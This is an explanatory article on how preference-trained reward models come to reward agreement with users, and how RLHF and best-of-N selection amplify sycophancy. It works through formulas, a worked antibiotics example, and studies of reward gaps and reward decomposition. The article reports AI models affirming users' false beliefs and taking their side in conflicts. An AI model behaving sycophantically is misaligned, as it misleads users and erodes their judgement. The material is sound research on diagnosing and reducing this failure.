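# Splitting learned rewards to separate sycophancy from helpfulness in language models

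## Preference training, reward models and sycophancy

Most language models that answer questions for the public have been trained on human judgements. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce more responses like those chosen. A person may choose a response because it is accurate, clear or kind, or because it agrees with what she already thinks, but the record of her choice does not show why she made it. A model trained on many such records can learn to affirm users' beliefs whether or not they are true, which researchers call sycophancy. Reward decomposition attempts to split the score used in this training into parts, so that developers can see how much of it rewards agreement and reduce that part without losing the rest.

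Suppose a user writes that antibiotics clear up colds, so she is going to finish the ones left over from last year. Her belief is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. One response warmly agrees and calls the plan sensible, while another tells her the tablets will not help. Nearly everything that follows depends on how training scores these two responses relative to each other.

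### From comparisons to a trained model

The language model under training is called the policy. For a prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$. The usual way to train a policy on preferences is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning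 from human feedback, or RLHF.

The link between a choice and a number is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the agreeing response about antibiotics has reward 1.5 and the correcting one 1.0 (invented figures), the formula predicts that people choose the agreeing one about 62% of the time. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues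 set it so that their contractors' own answers had an average reward of zero.

Reward models fit human preferences only roughly. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not seen about 70% of the time. The team also prioritized helpfulness to the user during training but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A single ranking records neither the disagreement between contractors nor the priorities behind their choices. A contractor who picks the friendly response about antibiotics for its tone contributes the same data as one who picks it because she too believes antibiotics work for colds.

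Training the policy then means raising its expected reward without letting it drift too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty is there because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert (2025) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a policy optimized hard enough against a proxy will produce responses that score well for bad reasons.

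If the policy could take any form at all, this objective would have an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Say the reference policy agrees with the antibiotics user 30% of the time and corrects her the other 70%, with the rewards given above. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy agrees 41% of the time; at $\beta = 0.25$ it agrees 76% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means greater optimisation strength. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the reciprocal of this coefficient, so in their formulas the direction is reversed.)

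Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-N selection they draw $N$ responses from the reference policy, score them all, and show the user the one with the highest reward:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

The number of draws, $N$, now sets the optimisation strength. With $N = 4$ and the same invented figures, the user sees an agreeing response whenever at least one of the four draws agrees with her, which again happens 76% of the time.

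Much recent work trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares responses to the same prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ sampled responses, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, give the advantage of response $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. If one response out of four agrees about the antibiotics and three correct her, the agreeing one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Those values would be the same if the difference in reward were a tenth as large, because the division by $s$ removes the scale. If all four responses earned the same reward there would be no advantage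 to learn from.

Preference training is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on text. Lambert places it between instruction fine-tuning, where the model learns to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. He says the preference stage mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A program can check a sum or run code, but it is harder to write one that judges a reply to someone who has a cold and shares a plan, and training for such replies still relies heavily on learned rewards.

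### What counts as sycophancy

The clearest cases are questions with a checkable answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a 2026 paper on measuring the behaviour, and its account of earlier definitions credits Sharma and colleagues with one that has become popular: giving responses that align with a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Shapira and colleagues turn this into a quantity. They let $A(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly a response endorses the stance in the prompt, and take a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{false}}$ in which that stance is false. The sycophancy of a policy is its average endorsement on those prompts:

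$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{false}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

The stance need not be explicit. A user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change has revealed one without stating it.

$A$ records whether a response endorses the user's stance, not whether that stance is true, so the restriction to false stances matters. If the user had written that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, the response that agreed with her would have been right, and any method that penalizes all agreement would penalize it too. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call that case genuine agreement, and they call agreement with a false stance sycophantic agreement. A model can also fail by contradicting a user who is correct.

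Ordinary error is harder to exclude. A model that is wrong about the medicine will agree with the antibiotics user, but it would have given her the same bad advice if she had stated no view. Shapira and colleagues intend to exclude such failures of competence, but the average above does not detect them by itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues first ask each question neutrally and keep only those the model answers correctly. If the model then says that 18 − 12 is 5 when the user claims to believe it is 5, the user's claim changed the answer. This filter probably has a drawback, because it discards the questions on which a model is unsure, and those may be where a stated belief sways it most.

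Using that filter, the same team tested whether models represent the two kinds of agreement differently. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by averaging a model's internal activations over examples of it and subtracting the average over the remaining examples. The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement almost coincide in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but are nearly perpendicular by layer 25, at about 0.07. When the researchers added the sycophantic direction to the activations of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, it agreed with more false claims, while its agreement with true ones barely changed. The examples used to compute these directions were sums and simple facts, and the experiments tested policies, the models that generate responses, rather than reward models. The results make separation look feasible, but leave open whether the two kinds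 of agreement are also separable in a reward model or in the comparisons used to train it.

Changing an answer is not sycophantic in itself either. If the user adds that a throat swab came back positive for streptococcus, the correct advice about antibiotics changes, and the response should too. The response should not change if she adds only that she is a nurse and is quite sure, because that changes nothing about colds. Mohsin and colleagues distinguish evidence from pressure in this way, and count claimed authority, emotional investment and repeated disagreement as pressure.

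*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts politeness, empathy and genuine agreement as sycophantic only when the support compromises independent judgement or omits a correction the user needed. Under this definition, a kind response that tells the user to leave the tablets in the cupboard is not sycophantic. The definition does not require a factual mistake, so it also covers cases with no reference answer.

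Those cases are the wider, social form of sycophancy. Suppose the user also mentions that she shouted at a pharmacist who refused her a new prescription, and asks whether she was wrong. A response might correct her about colds but still assure her that she did nothing to apologise for. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe social sycophancy as excessive preservation of a person's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to protect in company. They measured four varieties: validating the user's feelings, giving vague advice when clear advice was needed, accepting a doubtful framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict. On open-ended requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of responses, compared with 22% of human responses.

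That comparison alone can't rule out that the models simply apply more lenient norms than the people who answered. So the researchers also presented the same conflict from both sides. In 48% of cases, both parties got the answer that they were not in the wrong, which no consistent set of norms would produce.

Praise is also distinct from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates whether a model adopts a position from how highly it rates the position or the person holding it, so a response can correct the antibiotics user and still call her question brilliant. In experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement at every layer, and the researchers could increase praise with little effect on agreement, so a fix for one may not change the other.

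People tend to like social sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality even though reading them made participants less willing to repair a conflict. A method that learns from what people rate highly could therefore learn to produce such responses.

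Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered openly agreeing with a user's mistake on a verifiable matter, while only one covered quietly deferring to a user's supposed competence. The paper also surveyed 106 experts, and about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts were split over whether softened feedback or a reassuring tone counts as sycophancy. This disagreement affects model rankings. One benchmark, built on factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least.

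Sycophancy, defined broadly enough to cover both forms, means affirming a user's stated or implied view, or the user's conduct, beyond what evidence or sound judgement supports. Like most recent work, this definition describes a pattern in outputs and assumes no intention to flatter. It is much easier to measure whether a model affirms the user than whether the affirmation goes beyond what evidence or sound judgement supports.

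### Writing the reward as a sum

Reward decomposition writes the single score as a weighted combination:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 f_1(x,y) + w_2 f_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k f_k(x,y)$$

Each $f_i$ is a component, a score for one quality of the response, and each $w_i$ is a weight that says how much a unit of that quality adds to the total. A weight can be negative. The invented rewards for the two antibiotics responses might break down like this:

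| Component | Weight | Agreeing response | Correcting response | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Agreement with the user | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total reward | | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The totals show only that the agreeing response wins by half a point. The rows show that accuracy raises the reward, but that agreement outweighs it. They also suggest removing the agreement row while leaving warmth alone, which would make the correcting response win by half a point. However, many other sets of weights would produce the same two totals, and whether preference data can identify one set is a separate question.

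Researchers use the formula in two ways. The first is attribution, which means explaining the scores that an existing reward model gives. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, splits a score exactly into contributions from the parts of each layer. This is possible because a typical reward model computes its score by multiplying a final internal vector by a fixed set of weights, and that vector is the sum of what each layer of the network has added. But no part is guaranteed to correspond to accuracy or agreement. To attribute scores to named qualities, researchers have to choose the qualities first and then show that they account for the scores.

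In the second use, developers build the reward from separate components, choose the weights, and train the policy on the sum. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) does this for mathematical reasoning, with one term for a correct final answer, one for length and one for format, each of which a program can compute. Mohsin and colleagues use five terms for sycophancy, including one that rewards holding a position under pressure and one that penalises generic agreement. They selected the weights by experiment instead of learning them from preference data.

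A poor attribution describes a reward model incorrectly, whereas a poor component used in training changes the policy itself. An analyst can test the attribution against further scores from the same reward model. In training, if the term for agreement reacts to friendly phrasing, the policy will lose that phrasing, and the antibiotics user may get a colder response that is no more accurate than before.

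## How agreement with the user enters the reward and is amplified

The invented figures in the antibiotics example gave agreement a positive weight. In a real system, the reward model has to learn that weight from people's choices, and optimisation then has to carry it into the policy's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse these two steps separately, starting with optimisation. They treat the reward as fixed and calculate how the rate of agreement changes as the policy moves towards high-reward responses. They then work out what pattern of choices in the comparisons would produce such a reward.

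### What optimisation does to the rate of agreement

In their notation, a larger $\beta$ means greater optimisation strength, so the exponential factor in the exact solution $\pi^{*}_{\beta}$ becomes $e^{\beta r}$. Let $Z$ be the average of that factor over the reference policy's responses. To find the change in agreement, average the endorsement score $A$ under $\pi^{*}_{\beta}$ and subtract its average under the reference policy. The difference simplifies to a covariance:

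$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}_{\beta}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Training increases agreement with a mistaken user exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the responses the reference policy might give her, the agreeing ones tend to have larger factors. The equation holds at any optimisation strength. Sycophancy rises for the policy as a whole if the right-hand side is positive on average over the prompts where users are wrong, even if sycophancy falls on many of those prompts.

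The formula becomes easier to use if every response either agrees ($A = 1$) or corrects ($A = 0$). Write $p$ for the reference policy's probability of agreeing, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the antibiotics user 40% of the time, every agreeing response earns a reward of 1.0 and every correcting one earns 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is about 2.72, $m_0$ about 1.65 and $Z$ about 2.08. Agreement rises by 0.24 × 1.07 / 2.08, or 12 percentage points, to 52%. With the same rewards but a higher optimisation strength of $\beta = 4$, it reaches 83%.

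The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the reference policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely safe from amplification. With the same rewards, a policy that starts out agreeing 1% of the time agrees only 7% of the time at $\beta = 4$. But that is still a sevenfold increase, and stronger optimisation would raise it further, so confidence delays amplification more than it prevents it.

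When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change depends on average rewards alone:

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \beta\, p\,(1-p)\, \Delta(x), \qquad \Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 0]$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the reward gap, the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. If it is positive, a little optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic on that prompt, and if it is negative, less. In the example the gap is 0.5, and the approximation predicts a rise of 12 points at $\beta = 1$, almost exactly right. At $\beta = 4$ it predicts 48 points where the true figure is 43. The gap is also something a developer can measure without training anything, by scoring a sample of responses of each kind. (The same analysis yields a penalty on agreement just large enough to cancel the increase.)

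### Best-of-N selection and rare high rewards

Best-of-N selection leads to a similar result, but the order of the rewards matters instead of their size. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, each of the other $N-1$ draws must score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Shapira and colleagues show that

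$$\text{change in agreement} = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

provided that no two draws tie for the highest reward. In the example all agreeing responses do tie, but a direct count is simple. The user sees a correction only if all four draws correct her, so best-of-4 selection gives agreement $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87% of the time. If correcting responses earned 0.99 instead of 0.5, the result would still be 87%, whereas the policy trained at $\beta = 4$ would agree only 41% of the time. A reward gap too small to matter much in training can therefore decide nearly every case when developers select from several drafts.

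Because the gap compares averages, it can also wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues give a case where correcting responses usually earn less than agreeing ones but occasionally earn far more. The same can happen in the antibiotics example if the averages stay at 1.0 for agreeing responses and 0.5 for correcting ones, but nine in ten correcting responses earn 0 and the tenth, perhaps an unusually clear explanation of what antibiotics do, earns 5. The table compares the resulting rates of agreement.

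| Optimisation | Every correcting response earns 0.5 | One correcting response in ten earns 5, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 42% | 41% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 52% | 10% |
| $\beta = 4$ | 83% | Almost 0% |
| Best-of-4 | 87% | 70% |
| Best-of-16 | Over 99% | 37% |

The reward gap is 0.5 in both columns. In the right-hand column, it correctly predicts the direction of change only up to a $\beta$ of about 0.3. Above that, the rare excellent correction outweighs everything else. Best-of-N selection reverses direction later because four draws usually don't include an excellent correction.

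The harmful version reverses the roles. Suppose correcting responses always earn 1.0, while one agreeing response in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0. Correcting responses then earn half a point more on average, yet at $\beta = 1$ the policy agrees 79% of the time. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected training to reduce sycophancy on this prompt.

### From people's choices to the reward gap

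Optimisation amplifies a preference that is already in the reward. If the reward comes from a program that checks arithmetic, a positive gap means the check is badly written, but a learned reward can have a positive gap and still accurately summarise what people chose.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to mixed pairs, which are comparisons between a response that agrees with the mistaken user and one that corrects her. A comparison of two agreeing responses may show which is better written, but it gives no direct information about how agreement fares against correction. For each mixed pair, let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a person prefers the agreeing response $y_1$ to the correcting response $y_0$. With the Bradley-Terry model, the mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds of that choice:

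$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Each log-odds term is zero when people are evenly divided and positive when most of them choose agreement. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward. So $B(x)$ equals the reward gap if people's choices follow that model and the reward model has unlimited data and can take any form. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to a fairly mild preference, with people choosing the agreeing response 62% of the time. A policy optimised against a reward with this gap at $\beta = 4$ agrees 83% of the time.

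The reward gap can be negative even when people choose agreement more often than correction, because it is an average of log-odds, and a few strongly rejected responses can outweigh many that are mildly preferred. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the antibiotics user to double her dose, and it wins only 1% of the time. Across all mixed pairs, people still choose agreement 54% of the time. But the log-odds are about +0.41 for each ordinary agreeing response and −4.6 for the dangerous one, so the reward gap averages −0.09 and weak optimisation reduces agreement.

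Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win arbitrarily close to 100% of comparisons while the gap stays negative, but the extreme cases require implausible raters. If the ordinary agreeing responses won 95% of the time, the dangerous tenth of agreeing responses would have to lose at odds of more than 300 billion to one to bring the average below zero. Even in the milder case, a negative gap gives little protection. Exponential weighting gives almost no weight to responses with very low rewards, so in the double-dose example agreement starts to rise once $\beta$ passes about 0.1 and reaches 47% at $\beta = 1$. The policy learns to avoid the dangerous advice and gives more ordinary agreement instead.

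People's choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. It requires log-odds to add up, so that the log-odds of a first response beating a third equal those of the first beating the second plus those of the second beating the third. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses that break this rule, where $B(x)$ is about +0.32 but the fitted reward has a gap of about −0.07. They also show how large the misfit has to be before it matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. Then

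$$\Delta(x) \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is about 0.22, so a $B(x)$ of 0.5 guarantees a positive gap. An average error of five points would remove the guarantee.

$B(x)$ measures a preference for whatever stance the prompt contains, so it can be positive both for a user who thinks antibiotics cure colds and for one who thinks they are useless against any infection. Developers therefore can't remove this bias by collecting prompts from both sides of a question, although doing so would correct an ordinary political or medical slant.

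### Evidence that people favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues regressed recorded preferences on features of the responses and found that a response is more likely to be preferred if it matches the user's beliefs. More recent evidence comes from experiments on personal conflicts, rather than facts, that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers had judged the poster wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported the poster. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or matched the forum's judgment. In the third experiment, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

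Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They were 13% more willing to use the sycophantic model again in both the live chat and the one vignette experiment for which the paper gives a percentage. In those two experiments, they also rated the model's competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher. Sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the vignette experiments and 25% in the live chat. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. The team preregistered the main comparisons, but the analysis of the letters was exploratory.

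One of the imagined-dilemma experiments also varied tone, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings and did not change the advantage of the sycophantic replies. This suggests that people were rewarding the affirmation itself, and that a separate reward component for warmth would not account for their preference. The participants don't seem to have noticed that they were rewarding affirmation, since they rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, according to Stanford's account of the work, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Asking raters to mark down flattery may therefore achieve little.

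These experiments do not measure $B(x)$. Each participant rated one kind of advice on a seven-point scale and never chose between an agreeing and a correcting response to the same prompt. Participants judged the replies as users, while paid annotators usually follow written guidelines. All participants were in the United States. The experiments had no neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval when the researchers tried them.

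The same article reports that 11 models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. Stanford attributes the figure to two sets of prompts, general requests for advice and the Reddit posts. Humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of the general cases and, by construction, in none of the Reddit ones. The article's chart labels the models' results as differences from those baselines, averaging 48 and 51 respectively. The article never states the unit, but the 49% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, because a relative increase over zero has no meaning. The models would then have endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the general cases, compared with 58% if the increase were relative.

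The human baseline is open to dispute. In a July 2026 exchange of letters in *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Their critic, Meng, warned that reducing sycophancy could also make a system seem less empathetic. The dispute is about how much more sycophantic models are than people, and it does not affect the ratings from the three experiments.

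If raters tend to choose the response that matches their own beliefs, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The antibiotics user would mark down the correction more often than a stranger would, because the mistake is hers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that feedback from prompt authors produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than feedback from independent raters. This matters for any product that learns from users' ratings of their own conversations. In explaining a sycophantic 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI pointed to excessive weight on short-term feedback. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the advantage in rated quality was 0.46 points when participants discussed their own conflicts and 0.64 and 0.90 when they imagined someone else's. These results don't clearly support the conjecture,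 but the comparison is weak because participants who imagined a conflict were also answering as the user, and they read a single reply instead of holding a conversation. A proper test would ask prompt authors and strangers to compare the same pairs of responses.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

To measure how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, an existing set of tests. Some prompts include a tentative guess by the user, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. Others challenge the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with three small public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to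 7 billion parameters.

On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, agreeing responses received a higher average reward than correcting ones. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model was no safer within this range of sizes. Where the average reward favoured correction, weak optimisation should make a policy less sycophantic.

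Several weaknesses in the measurement could affect the 30 to 40% figure. The instruction to agree also told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably made those responses more assertive and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for that style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. One of their prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer. If the 30 to 40% includes those prompts, it overstates how often the reward favours a false belief. The reward models are also much smaller than many used in deployed systems, for which the rate could be higher or lower.

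The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts into those with positive and negative gaps and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different policy, a version of Llama 3 that had not yet had preference training. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with positive gaps and decreased on those with negative gaps. Some agreement was expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. The result is still informative because the gap was measured on responses written to specific instructions, yet it predicted the direction of change for responses that another policy produced without them. It also suggests that rare extreme rewards did not reverse the overall pattern in either group, even though the reward distributions the paper plots for three prompts are skewed to varying degrees.

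Evidence about training is more limited. Shapira and colleagues compared the Llama 3 policy with a public version trained with reinforcement learning, and found the trained version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. They did not train the policy against the reward models they had measured, so the increase cannot be attributed to the gaps in those models. The increase is also somewhat surprising because most of the measured gaps were not positive. A few large positive gaps could outweigh many small negative ones, or the reward used to train the public model may have favoured agreement more often.

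A third possibility, which the theory does not cover, is that the policy learns to agree with users where the gap is positive and then also agrees on questions where the reward favours correction. This could happen because a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. The theorems about training assume instead that the policy reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately, and those about reward learning assume unlimited comparisons.

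## Attributing a reward to named qualities

A positive reward gap doesn't show why agreeing responses earn more than correcting ones, since the agreeing responses may also be warmer or more confident. Researchers usually separate these influences with regression. They score each response on a list of named qualities, then fit the weights that best predict which response people chose. Each weight estimates how much a quality matters to that choice when the others stay the same.

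### Regressing human choices on qualities

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied this method to 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices collected by Anthropic. They used a language model to brainstorm qualities that might matter and kept 23, including truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. GPT-4 then judged which response in each pair had more of each quality. The team recorded its verdict on quality $i$ as $\phi_i$, which is +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, and fitted

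$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23}\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum. The researchers used a Bayesian version, which starts by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero and gives a range of plausible values for each.

The fitted model used 23 qualities and predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not seen, nearly matching the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single quality changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive qualities, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The team refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time,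 and also tried hiding individual qualities. Agreement remained among the most predictive, although assertiveness sometimes ranked higher.

A six-point difference can have a large effect on a policy. In the formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. If two kinds of response differed only in this way, a policy that initially agreed with the antibiotics user 40% of the time would agree 64% of the time at the higher optimisation strength used earlier ($\beta = 4$ in Shapira and colleagues' notation).

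Suppose a regression gives weights of 0.8 for accuracy, 0.4 for agreement and 0.6 for warmth, and the antibiotics user could receive either a warm response that agrees with her or a curt one that corrects her.

| Quality | Weight | Warm agreement | Curt correction | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Agreement | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Warmth | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
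| Total | | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Total without agreement | | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The agreeing response scores 0.2 higher than the correction, and people would choose it about 55% of the time. Without the agreement term, it would score 0.2 lower than the correction. But a correction that was also warm would score 1.4, which is 0.4 more than the agreeing response even with the agreement term included. The reward favours agreement here partly because the only correction available is cold.

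Sharma and colleagues found something similar in a separate experiment with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the correction when that also explained why the user was wrong, although for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 drafts. Much of the bare corrections' disadvantage seems to have come from missing information rather than from disagreeing with the user.

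A positive weight on agreement doesn't determine whether optimisation will increase sycophancy either. When the team used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the policy became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor feedback to what the user liked. The reward combines agreement with other qualities, so whether optimisation favours agreement depends on which responses the policy produces.

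### Whether the user was right

The regression had no term for whether the user's belief was true, so its weight for agreement covers both genuine and sycophantic agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade both the user's claim and the response. The model's verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied the model to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, which records the votes of people comparing responses on a public website, and to Community Alignment, which records the choices of annotators in five countries.

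The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

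In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the original finding, the preference for agreeable responses is much stronger when users make a valid factual claim than when they make an invalid moral one. When the user is right, the agreeable response is usually also the accurate one, so the +14.5 margin may mostly reflect accuracy. Some of what the regression attributed to agreement may therefore have been a preference for accuracy. These margins can't replace the regression, though, because they don't hold other qualities constant.

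Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because of its large margin on invalid moral claims. Its voters wrote the prompts themselves, whereas HH-RLHF's paid workers chose between responses as if they had written the prompts. The result therefore fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who write prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do. The support is weak because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that generated the responses.

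Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many comparisons in which the user is right may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

### Reward models built from scored qualities

The same formula can serve as the reward itself. Go and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with compositional preference models, which score a response on qualities chosen in advance and combine the scores.

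A fixed set of weights is crude, because warmth matters more in a reply to someone who is grieving than in a reply about a spreadsheet. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, predicts 19 separate scores and uses a second component, the gating network, to set their weights according to the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = g_1(x) f_1(x,y) + g_2(x) f_2(x,y) + \dots + g_{19}(x) f_{19}(x,y)$$

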